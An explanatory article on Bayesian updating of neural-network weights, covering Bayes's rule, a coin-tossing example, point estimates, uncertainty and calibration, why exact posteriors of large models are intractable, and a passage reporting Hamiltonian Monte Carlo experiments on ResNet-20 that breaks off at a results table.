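# Exact and approximate Bayesian updating in large models, and why deployed systems use point estimates

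## Bayes's rule applied to the weights of a model

In Bayesian learning, the learner assigns a probability to every hypothesis under consideration and uses Bayes's rule, a theorem of probability, to revise all of those probabilities as data come in. When the learner is a neural network, each hypothesis is a setting of its weights (or parameters), the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A toy network has a few dozen weights, while a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding agents, can have hundreds of billions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives a figure of 552 billion for the main body of DeepSeek's model.

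Developers train models of that size by searching for one good setting of the weights instead of applying Bayes's rule. They release that setting and leave it unchanged until the next round of training. How much they lose by taking this shortcut depends on what the full rule would have produced.

### The rule and its four parts

Write w for one complete setting of the weights and D for the data. Then

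p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The four terms have standard names, which Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, lay out for readers from both statistics and machine learning:

- The prior, p(w), is the probability the learner gives to each setting of the weights before seeing the data.
- The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed data under a given setting.
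- The evidence, p(D), also known as the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior: p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw. It is a single number, the same for every w, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. For a large network nobody can compute this integral.
- The posterior, p(w | D), is the probability of each setting after the data are in.

Dividing both sides by the prior shows that a setting of the weights gains probability if its likelihood is above the evidence and loses probability if it is below. The evidence is the prior-weighted average of the likelihood, so the settings that gain are those that predicted the data better than average.

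The prior is hard to choose for a neural network, because nobody has an opinion about what an individual weight should be. Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020) concede this in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, but argue that every learning algorithm has some implicit prior and that Bayesian methods at least make it explicit.

People rarely want a posterior over weights for its own sake. They want predictions, and those come from the Bayesian model average:

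p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is a new input and y a possible output. Each setting of the weights gives a prediction, which counts in proportion to that setting's posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, point out that the formula is uncontroversial because it only applies the sum and product rules of probability.

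### All at once or one at a time

Suppose the data come in two parts, D₁ and D₂, which are independent once w is fixed: to someone who already knew the right weights, D₁ would give no further help in predicting D₂. The likelihood then splits into a product, and

p(w | D₁, D₂) ∝ [ p(w) × p(D₁ | w) ] × p(D₂ | w)

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that does not depend on w". The bracket is the posterior after D₁ alone, again up to such a factor. So a learner who has processed D₁ can throw it away, treat the posterior as a new prior, multiply by the likelihood of D₂, and end up exactly where a learner who waited for all the data would be. *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) has a compact phrase for this: "yesterday's posterior becomes today's prior". The order makes no difference either, since a product comes out the same whichever factor goes first.

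*Batch learning equals online learning in Bayesian supervised learning* (Lê, 2025) proves the equivalence for observations that are independent given the weights, even if they follow different distributions. The proof drops technical conditions that earlier versions relied on. The idea is much older, and Lê traces it through Abraham Wald's work on sequential analysis in the 1940s to the Kalman filter of about 1960, which tracks a moving system by reusing each posterior as the next prior.

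Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2025) stress in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* that exact updating treats all data points identically, so an observation from the first day counts as much as one from the last. Ordinary network training doesn't guarantee this, and the order of the data affects the result.

A learner's belief state is the information it must keep to compute its next update correctly. In exact Bayesian learning, that information is the posterior, and the learner must generally keep the posterior's value for every possible w.

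### Three heads in three tosses

The full calculation is short for a coin, whose only "weight" is θ, the probability of heads. Suppose the prior is uniform, so that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before the coin is tossed, and three tosses all come up heads.

The likelihood of three heads is θ³. The evidence is the average of θ³ over the prior, which is 1/4. Dividing gives a posterior density of 4θ³. The model average then gives the probability that the next toss is a head:

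∫ θ × 4θ³ dθ = 4/5 = 0.8

This posterior belongs to the family of Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). A head multiplies the density by θ, which adds one to a, and a tail multiplies it by 1−θ, which adds one to b. Three heads therefore change the distribution from Beta(1,1) to Beta(2,1), Beta(3,1) and then Beta(4,1), and the predicted probability of a head rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. The product of the first three predictions is 1/4, which is again the evidence. In general, the evidence is the product of the probabilities the learner assigned to each observation just before seeing it.

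If the next flip is tails, the posterior becomes Beta(4,2) and the predicted probability of heads drops to 2/3. The posterior would be the same if the tails had come before the three heads.

The maximum-likelihood estimate, by contrast, is the value of θ that makes the data most probable. For three heads that value is 1.0, so a learner who relies on it must conclude that tails is impossible. The University of British Columbia's *Bayesian statistics 1* lecture slides show that, after three white swans, maximum likelihood likewise rules out a black one.

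The figure of 0.8 is correct for someone who started from a uniform prior, but other priors can give different answers. Tewari (2025), in *Discrete Binary Distributions*, a Cambridge lecture, compares that learner with one who starts from Beta(3,3), which favours a fair coin. After one head, they predict 2/3 and 4/7. After three heads, they would predict 0.8 and 0.67. More tosses would bring the predictions closer together, but after only three the prior still affects them considerably.

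The coin is easy because its belief state is small. Two stored numbers, a and b, are enough for every later update, however many tosses the learner has seen. Statisticians call the counts of heads and tails sufficient statistics, because nothing else in the data gives information about θ. The estimate 1.0 alone is not enough, because it doesn't record how many tosses produced it. After one tail, the new maximum-likelihood estimate should be 0.75 if there were three earlier tosses and 0.9997 if there were three thousand.

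### Maximum likelihood and MAP

A point estimate is one setting of the weights that stands in for the whole posterior. Two kinds come up constantly:

- The maximum-likelihood estimate is the w that maximises p(D | w). The prior plays no part.
- The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the w that maximises p(D | w) × p(w), or equivalently log p(D | w) + log p(w). It is the peak of the posterior.

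Maximum likelihood and maximum a posteriori estimation do not require the evidence, because dividing every value by the same constant does not move the peak. Much of their appeal is that they replace an integral over all settings of the weights with a search for a single setting.

With a uniform prior, the MAP and maximum-likelihood estimates coincide, so the MAP estimate for the coin is also 1.0 and tails are still impossible. A Beta(2,2) prior, which mildly favors values away from 0 and 1, gives a Beta(5,2) posterior with a peak at 0.8 and a mean of about 0.71. MAP can therefore fix the absurd prediction if the prior is suitable, but the estimate is still a single number that doesn't show how wide the posterior was.

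Jospin and colleagues describe ordinary network training as maximum likelihood estimation, or as MAP estimation when the developer adds regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights. For instance, taking the logarithm of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on zero gives a penalty on the sum of squared weights.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

A forecast of 0.8 for heads can mean that the learner knows the coin well and it lands heads four times in five, or that the learner has seen only three tosses and has little idea what the coin does. The literature calls randomness in the data aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about the weights epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. In language, as Duffield and colleagues note, the choice between synonyms or the opening of a sentence is aleatoric, because no amount of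 reading can determine which word a writer will begin with.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a split based on variance, which is easy to work out by hand. If p is the probability that one setting of the weights gives to an outcome, then

total variance = average of p(1−p) + variance of p

with both terms on the right taken over the posterior. For the coin after three heads this is 0.160 = 0.133 + 0.027. Now take a learner who has seen 399 heads and 99 tails. The posterior is Beta(400,100), the forecast is again 0.8 and the total is again 0.160, but the epistemic part has fallen to about 0.0003. A point estimate of 0.8 would look the same in both cases, since with a single setting of the weights the variance of p is zero by construction.

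A more common version replaces variance with entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions, and the epistemic part is the difference. After three heads, the total is 0.72 bits, of which 0.60 are aleatoric and 0.12 are epistemic.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that the "aleatoric" term is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and can be a bad one. The coin is an example. If it has heads on both sides, unlimited tosses would reduce the remaining uncertainty to zero, yet the posterior after three heads gives an aleatoric variance of 0.133. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which estimators of data noise flagged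 unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimators of ignorance did, and concludes that an exact split is not available. The distinction is still useful if the numbers are treated as estimates rather than measurements.

Calibration is a separate matter because it compares forecasts with outcomes. A model is well calibrated if the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. The usual score is the expected calibration error (ECE). Predictions are sorted into bins by stated confidence, and each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its accuracy. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a model gets 48 of 60 predictions right at 90 percent confidence and 24 of 40 right at 60 percent confidence. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

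A low ECE does not make a model useful. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts do not distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Bayes's rule does not guarantee calibration either. Modern networks tend to be overconfident, as Wilson and Izmailov observe, and averaging over a posterior makes forecasts less confident, as it did when it moved the coin forecast from 1.0 to 0.8. But the averaged forecasts match real frequencies only to the extent that the prior and the likelihood match the world.

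### How a language model gets its weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training starts from random weights and a huge body of text. At each step the computer draws a minibatch, a small share of that text, and measures the loss: the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. It then works out the gradient, the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, write the basic step as

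w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) × g(t)

where g is the gradient on the minibatch and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. Too small a rate makes training slow, and too large a rate can make it diverge. Bigger minibatches use the hardware better, but past a certain point they give a worse model for the same amount of data, partly because fewer steps fit into it.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete recipe for a fairly small model of 16 billion weights. The main training run covered 7.1 trillion tokens in minibatches of 4,096 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, which comes to about 16.8 million tokens per step and about 423,000 steps. The loss ended near 1.7, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18 percent on the correct next token. Much larger runs take a similar number of steps because their minibatches are larger too. The biggest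 model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on 33 trillion tokens in minibatches of up to 94.4 million tokens, which requires at least about 350,000 steps.

In Bayesian terms, this is a search for a point estimate. The loss is minus the log-likelihood per token, so lowering it raises the likelihood. Liu and colleagues also apply weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero and acts roughly like a prior centred there. Shorter stages follow the main run, using selected text, worked examples, human-style preferences and tasks with checkable answers. Each stage starts from the single set of weights produced by the previous one.

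### Three meanings of "update"

The word "update" covers three different events in this field, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A posterior update is what Bayes's rule prescribes. New data arrive, and the probability of every setting of the weights changes.

A gradient step moves one setting a short distance. It changes no probabilities over weights, because ordinary training never holds any.

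Users notice a new release, in which the developer puts into service the result of a training event, a run that changes the weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed DeepSeek-V4-Flash in this way, as a larger network with a redesigned architecture. A single release can involve hundreds of thousands of gradient steps. Between releases the weights are frozen, and conversations with users do not change them.

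Gradient training routinely reuses the same data, whereas a posterior update should count each observation only once. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran two epochs, or full passes, over their worked examples. A learner who applied Bayes's rule twice to the same three heads would arrive at Beta(7,1) and forecast a 0.875 probability of heads on the next toss, having counted six heads when only three fell.

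## Why the exact posterior of a large network cannot be computed

A computer can easily score one setting of a network's weights by running the network over the training data, summing the log-probabilities of the correct answers, and adding the logarithm of the prior. Comparing scores shows how plausible one setting is relative to another. The computation becomes difficult when a learner needs information about all the settings at once, which is the purpose of a posterior.

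### The evidence integral

For the coin, the evidence was the integral of θ³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/4. A neural network's likelihood passes the weights through layers of nonlinear functions, and nobody has a formula for the integral of the result. This is already true of very simple networks. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, study networks with a single layer of hidden units, the elements between input and output that each take a weighted sum of the inputs and apply a nonlinear function to it. Their posterior is

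p(w | D) = p(w) × exp(−β ℓ(w)) / ∫ p(w) × exp(−β ℓ(w)) dw

where ℓ(w) is half the sum of the squared errors and β controls how strongly the data count. The top of the fraction is easy to compute for any given w. The bottom has no closed form.

Computing the posterior on a numerical grid is infeasible even for a small network. With ten trial values per weight, a network of 80 weights needs 10^80 grid points, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

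Another option is to draw settings at random from the prior, weight each by its likelihood, and average. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (Bruna and Han, 2024) cites a general result that this method needs roughly exp(KL) draws. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(posterior/prior) under the posterior, and it measures how much the data have changed the learner's beliefs. For three heads in three tosses, KL is 0.64, so a couple of draws give a rough answer. If a network has 100 weights with uniform priors and the data only rule out half the range of each, exp(KL) is 2^100, so the method needs about 10^30 draws.

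Some methods can sample from the posterior without computing the evidence integral, p(D). Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this with a random walk through weight space that uses only ratios of posterior probabilities, in which p(D) cancels. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But it has to reach every region that matters, and whether it does so in reasonable time depends on the shape of the posterior.

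### No short summary of the data

The learner in the coin example could discard the tosses and keep two counts. The Darmois-Koopman-Pitman theorem, from the 1930s, shows roughly that among smooth models, only the exponential families (which include the coin and the Gaussian) have a summary that stays the same size as the data grow. Neural networks are generally outside these families. Each new example multiplies the posterior by a factor that depends on the weights in its own complicated way, and a million such factors do not reduce to a few totals.

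Counts of how often each token followed each context could replace the training text when computing a language model's posterior. But long passages almost never repeat word for word, so the table of counts would be about as big as the text.

The training text, the prior and the network's design together determine the posterior exactly, so a developer who keeps all three has, in a sense, stored an exact belief state. The storage is manageable. The 33 trillion tokens used for the largest DeepSeek-V4 model take up about 132 terabytes at four bytes each. But this belief state is nearly useless for prediction, because finding the relative probability of a single setting of the weights requires running the network over the whole corpus. By the usual rule of thumb, that takes about a third as much computation as training on the corpus once.

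### Storing a single Gaussian

Suppose the learner gives up on the true shape of the posterior and settles for a Gaussian. The mean takes one number per weight. The covariance matrix, which records how each pair of weights varies together, has n(n+1)/2 distinct entries for n weights:

| Weights | Distinct covariance entries | Storage at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1 megabyte |
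| 7 billion | 2.45 × 10^19 | 49 exabytes |
| 552 billion | 1.52 × 10^23 | 305 zettabytes |

The 7 billion weights fit in 14 gigabytes, so the covariance matrix is 3.5 billion times the size of the model. The standard way to sample from a Gaussian starts by factorising its covariance matrix, which takes about n³/3 operations for n weights. For 7 billion weights, this would take about 3,600 years on a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second.

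The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix matter because a change in one weight can offset a change in another. If two weights affect the output only through their sum, the data can determine the sum precisely while leaving each weight almost undetermined. A Gaussian that ignores the covariance between weights cannot represent this dependence. Practical methods still keep only the diagonal or a low-rank part of the matrix, because the full matrix is too large to store.

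### Copies, separate peaks and flat directions

Unlike a Gaussian, which has one peak, a network's posterior has a great many, and some are equivalent copies of others. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, because the next layer sums over the units' contributions and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 100 units therefore has 100!, or about 10^158, equivalent arrangements of every solution whose units all differ. Two such layers have about 10^316. With the tanh function, whose output changes sign when its input does, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also changes nothing, which adds a factor of 2^100 per layer. If the prior treats all units alike, as the usual Gaussian prior does, every copy has the same posterior probability.

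Swapping a network's hidden units gives a copy with different weights but the same output. The posterior mean averages the weights of such copies, which can produce a network with a different output. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of x as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Its incoming weights are +1 and −1, and those of the swapped copy are −1 and +1. Averaging them gives 0 and 0, and a network with those weights outputs zero for every x.

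The Bayesian model average avoids this problem because it averages predictions instead of weights. All 10^158 copies make the same predictions, so a sampler that explores only one of them gets the same average. The large number of copies is therefore a weak argument against Bayesian prediction, though it is a good reason to distrust a Gaussian centred on the posterior mean.

Peaks that correspond to different functions are a more serious problem, because the model average has to weight each by its share of the posterior. MCMC often mixes slowly when the posterior has several peaks, as *Posterior Sampling in High Dimension via Diffusion Processes* (2023) notes. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem for Langevin sampling, a form of MCMC that repeatedly moves uphill in log-probability and adds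 random noise. For a mixture of just two well-separated Gaussians, the constant that governs the sampler's speed of convergence is exponentially small in the separation. A run that starts near one peak soon samples that peak accurately, but the proportions between the peaks can stay wrong for a very long time. The samples can look normal even then, because they don't reveal peaks the run never visited.

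The posterior also hardly changes in some directions. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output. If a unit computes max(0, z), doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged. The likelihood is constant along such paths, so only the prior shapes the posterior there. A shortage of data has a similar effect. McDonald and Barron's likelihood depends on each unit's weights only through their products with the N input vectors, so when a unit has more than N incoming weights, changing them in some directions doesn't affect the fit.

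### Four hardness theorems

Complexity theory offers some evidence that no algorithm, however clever, gets round these difficulties in every case. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

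Cooper (1990) proved that computing exact probabilities in belief networks is NP-hard, as Ajroud, Omri and colleagues (2012) recount in *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks*. A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with a table for each variable that gives the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of its parents in the diagram. It is not a neural network. Assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute exact probabilities in every belief network.

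Kwisthout and de Campos's *Lecture notes* give a short proof of a stronger result. The proof turns a logical formula with n variables into a network in which each variable is a fair coin flip and each "and", "or" and "not" is a node. The probability that the final node is true is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n. In their example, "not (x₁ or x₂), or not x₃", five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the probability is 5/8. Computing such probabilities exactly is therefore at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as finding out whether it has any.

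**Dagum and Luby (1993)** extended the result to approximation. Again assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation for belief networks in general. The difficulty comes from conditioning on something rare. Flipping the coins 10,000 times would estimate 5/8 to within about a percentage point. But if a formula with 50 variables has a single solution, flipping a coin for each variable finds it about once in 10^15 attempts, and a learner who observes that the formula is true needs that solution to know the variables' values.

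*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) takes the prior from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. The task is to sample images that could have produced a set of noisy linear measurements, such as a blurred or partly hidden picture. The paper assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and on which cryptography relies. It concludes that for some priors every posterior sampler takes more than polynomial time, even though sampling from the prior is fast.

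The proof uses a prior that generates pairs (s, f(s)), where f is a one-way function. Generating a pair is easy because it only requires picking s and computing f(s). Sampling from the posterior after observing f(s) requires recovering s, which amounts to inverting f. Much of the paper is about encoding the pairs so that a reasonably small network can represent the prior. Under the stronger assumption that some one-way function on m bits takes exponential time to invert, the sampler also needs time exponential in m, the number of measurements. In that case, simple trial and error is close to the best possible general method.

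Bruna and Han reach a similar conclusion without relying on cryptography. Their prior is uniform over lists of +1s and −1s, and their measurements are again linear with Gaussian noise. The posterior is an Ising model, a model from physics in which pairs of such variables tend to agree or to disagree. If the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise couplings differ by more than 2, no efficient sampler works in general unless NP = RP, where RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time. Known methods work when the difference is below 1. The difficulty isn't specific to discrete variables, because it remains when narrow Gaussians replace the ±1 values.

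In all four, the unknowns are diseases and symptoms or the pixels of a picture, not network weights. The closest results for weights concern training. McDonald and Barron list several proofs that fitting a single-hidden-layer network perfectly to arbitrary data is NP-hard. Sampling from the posterior is at least as hard in the worst case. If the assumed noise is low enough, nearly all of the posterior probability lies close to weights that fit the data as well as possible, so a fast general sampler would find them.

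### Worst cases and actual networks

Training is NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers train networks every day, so we can infer little about practice from such theorems. NP-hardness alone does not explain why companies use point estimates instead of exact inference, because finding the best point estimate is also NP-hard.

A hardness theorem rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but its proof needs only one family of hard instances, and real problems may look nothing like that family. In *Measuring the Hardness of Stochastic Sampling on Bayesian Networks with Deterministic Causalities*, Yu and van Engelen (2012) measured how often a sampler had to reject a draw because it was impossible. The rejection rate was 0 percent on three versions of a medical network called CPCS, the largest with 422 variables, but 98 percent on Pathfinder, a medical network with only 109 variables.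 Both networks belong to a class for which inference is NP-hard.

The difficulty also depends on how closely the samples must follow the posterior. Parulekar and colleagues settle for less than exact posterior sampling and show that, under mild conditions, it can be done in polynomial time. They sample from a distribution that is close overall to the posterior for a slightly blurred prior and that also matches the true posterior locally, within each peak. This does not contradict Gupta and colleagues, because the proportions between the true posterior's peaks can still be wrong.

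Nobody has proved that the posterior of a particular trained language model is hard to sample. The case against exact inference at this scale is strong, but it rests mostly on engineering obstacles: each pass over the data takes a lot of computation, the parameter space is very large, and no practical test can show that a sampler has found all the important peaks.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

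Some lower bounds on inference relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP that has turned out to be false. ETH held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or".

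OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, set out the consequences in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps, with an exponent that grows more slowly than n. This running time is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month.

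The new algorithms count solutions as well as find them, and so does the one in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Counting solutions is exact inference by the construction in the lecture notes, so exact inference in belief networks built from such formulas now takes less than exponential time in theory, but nothing changes in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the solvers already in use.

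The inference result most affected is a theorem about treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. The treewidth of a belief network is measured after linking all parents that share a child and ignoring the direction of the arrows. The standard exact algorithm takes time exponential in the treewidth but only linear in the size of the network, so large networks with small treewidth are easy. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010) set out to show that efficient inference requires bounded treewidth. Assuming ETH, they argued, no algorithm can solve arbitrary networks of unbounded treewidth in polynomial time. They converted constraint-satisfaction problems into belief networks while keeping the treewidth almost unchanged, and then applied an earlier ETH-based bound for those problems.

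The conversion is still correct, and so is the statement "if ETH, then small treewidth is necessary", but with a false premise that statement supports no lower bound. The same goes for the earlier bound in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009), which uses the same result on constraint satisfaction, and for Kwisthout's (2015) extension to finding the most probable joint assignment. Their conclusions may well be true, but they now need another argument. As Fortnow points out, the failure of the hypothesis does not make its implications false, and nobody has produced a fast algorithm for networks of large treewidth. One possible starting point is *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022), which shows that inference is among the hardest problems in certain complexity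 classes, a kind of result that does not depend on ETH.

Cooper's theorem, Dagum and Luby's, Bruna and Han's, and the main result of Gupta and colleagues do not assume ETH. Gupta and colleagues also give an exponential bound, which they say would extend to shallow networks if the one-way function were simple enough. They note that in many candidate functions, each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Inverting such a function on m bits is a satisfiability problem with m variables and short clauses, which the new algorithm solves in less than exponential time. Functions that simple can therefore no longer support the exponential bound, though they may still support the weaker one.

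### Where exact or fast inference works

In a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, storage is the only obstacle to computing the exact posterior. For example, suppose a single weight w has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the observations are y = wx + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The log-posterior is a sum of quadratic terms, so the posterior is Gaussian. Each observation adds x² to its precision (one over the variance) and xy to a running total, and the mean is the total divided by the precision. After observing y = 2 at x = 1 and y = 3 at x = 2, the precision is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and the mean is (2 + 6)/6, or about 1.33. The precision and mean fully specify the posterior, as the two counts did for the coin. The evidence also has a closed form. With d weights, the learner must store about d²/2 numbers, which is feasible for a thousand weights but not for seven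 billion.

McDonald and Barron show where a neural network departs from this case. The curvature of the network's log-posterior has two terms. The first always bends the log-posterior downwards. The second contains the errors multiplied by the second derivative of the hidden units' activation function, and it can bend the log-posterior either way. If the activation function is linear, the second term is zero and the posterior is log-concave, meaning its logarithm never bends upwards. A log-concave density has no separate peaks, and samplers with polynomial-time guarantees exist for it.

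Their remedy is to add an auxiliary variable for every pair of a data point and a hidden unit, equal to the unit's weighted input plus Gaussian noise. Once those variables are given, the posterior over the weights gains an extra downward-bending term, and if the noise is small enough this outweighs the troublesome one. The sampler first draws the auxiliary variables and then draws the weights given those variables. Both steps are fast if both distributions are log-concave. The second always is. For the first, the proof needs

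K × d ≥ C × (βN)²

where K is the number of hidden units, d the number of inputs to each, N the number of observations and C a constant that depends on the range of the data and the scale of the network. (A milder condition also limits K.) An earlier paper by the same pair, McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*, used the idea to sample one unit at a time.

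The condition requires a very large number of weights. With the network's scale set to 1 and everything else as favourable as the theorem allows, C is about 158, so a thousand observations at β = 1 require 158 million weights. With a million observations, the same network would need β = 0.001, which amounts to assuming a thousand times as much noise variance. The requirement is less unreasonable than it looks, because repeating the inputs can supply the extra weights without making the network more expressive. But McDonald and Barron could not combine fast sampling with a guarantee that the resulting predictions are accurate, and they leave the choice of sampler and its settings to later work. The theorem also holds the outgoing weights fixed, so it does not cover even a network with two trained layers.

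## What near-exact inference showed on small networks

With enough hardware, researchers can come close to the exact posterior of a small network. Their experiments give some idea of how useful exact updating would be if compute were not a constraint.

If the true weights are a draw from the prior and the likelihood correctly describes how the data arise, no forecast has a better expected log score (the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) than the Bayesian model average. For the coin after three heads, a forecast of q for another head has an expected log score of 0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1−q), which is highest at q = 0.8. This expectation averages over all the coins the prior allows, so another forecast can do better on a particular coin, as a forecast of 1.0 does on a coin with two heads. If the prior or the likelihood is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. People choose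 priors for neural networks mostly for convenience, so only experiments can show whether the exact posterior predicts well.

### How HMC draws a sample

The most precise tool for such experiments is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose valleys are the regions of high posterior probability. Write f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w). Each new sample takes four steps:

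1. Draw a random momentum m, with one entry per weight, from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Simulate the particle's motion in small "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each one adds (Δ/2) × ∇f(w) to the momentum, adds Δ × m to the weights, and then adds (Δ/2) × ∇f(w) to the momentum again, with the gradient taken at the new position. The gradient ∇f(w) covers the entire training set.
3. After a fixed number of leapfrog steps, accept the new weights w′ with probability min(1, exp[f(w′) − f(w) + ½|m|² − ½|m′|²]), where m′ is the final momentum.
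4. If the move fails, count the old weights as a sample once more. Either way, start again with a fresh momentum.

Suppose a single weight has a Gaussian posterior with mean 0 and variance 1, so that f(w) = −w²/2 up to a constant. The particle starts at w = 1 with momentum m = 0.5, and the step size Δ is 0.5. The first half-step lowers the momentum to 0.25, the weight moves to 1.125, and the second half-step takes the momentum to about −0.03. The total energy, ½w² + ½m², has risen from 0.625 to 0.633, so the algorithm accepts the move with probability exp(−0.008), or about 99 percent. A perfect simulation would conserve energy and never reject a move. Leapfrog steps have a small error, so without the accept-or-reject step the chain would settle into a slightly wrong distribution.

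The particle has to travel far, or successive samples will be nearly identical. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, recommend a trajectory of length πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. In a Gaussian distribution of that width, the particle oscillates, and after a quarter of a cycle its position depends only on its random starting momentum. The steps also have to be tiny. When they raised the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0001, the average acceptance probability fell from 72 to 22 percent.

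Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) explain in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that the squared energy error grows in proportion to the number of weights, and that the acceptance rate falls exponentially as that error grows. A larger network therefore needs more, smaller steps to cover the same distance.

### Sixty-one million passes over the data

Izmailov and colleagues ran their main experiment on ResNet-20, an image-recognition network with about 270,000 weights. They used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, so that the images divided evenly among 512 TPUs (Google's AI chips), with 80 on each.

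The researchers made two changes to the usual recipe so that the likelihood would be well defined. They left out data augmentation, which means training on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images. They also replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its minibatch, with a method that treats each image separately.

With a prior variance of 1/5, the recommended trajectory has length 0.70248, and at a step size of 0.00001 it takes 70,248 leapfrog steps. Each step requires one gradient over all the images. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each as warm-up and kept the next 240:

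3 chains × 290 samples × 70,248 steps = 61,115,760 passes over the data

The ordinary network used for comparison took 500 passes over its training data, so HMC needed about 122,000 times as much computation. One sample took roughly an hour on the 512 chips. Training a language model takes about one pass over most of its text, so the same number of HMC passes would take some 61 million times as much computation as training the model, even before allowing for the smaller steps.

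### Better on clean images, worse on corrupted ones

The comparison methods were a single network trained by ordinary minibatch stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a deep ensemble of 50 such networks. All the methods used the same architecture and images. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test photographs with 16 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five intensities.

| Method | Passes over the data | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
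|---|---|---|---|
| One SGD network | 500 | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 25,000 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| HMC | 61 million (three chains) | 89.6% | 70.9% |

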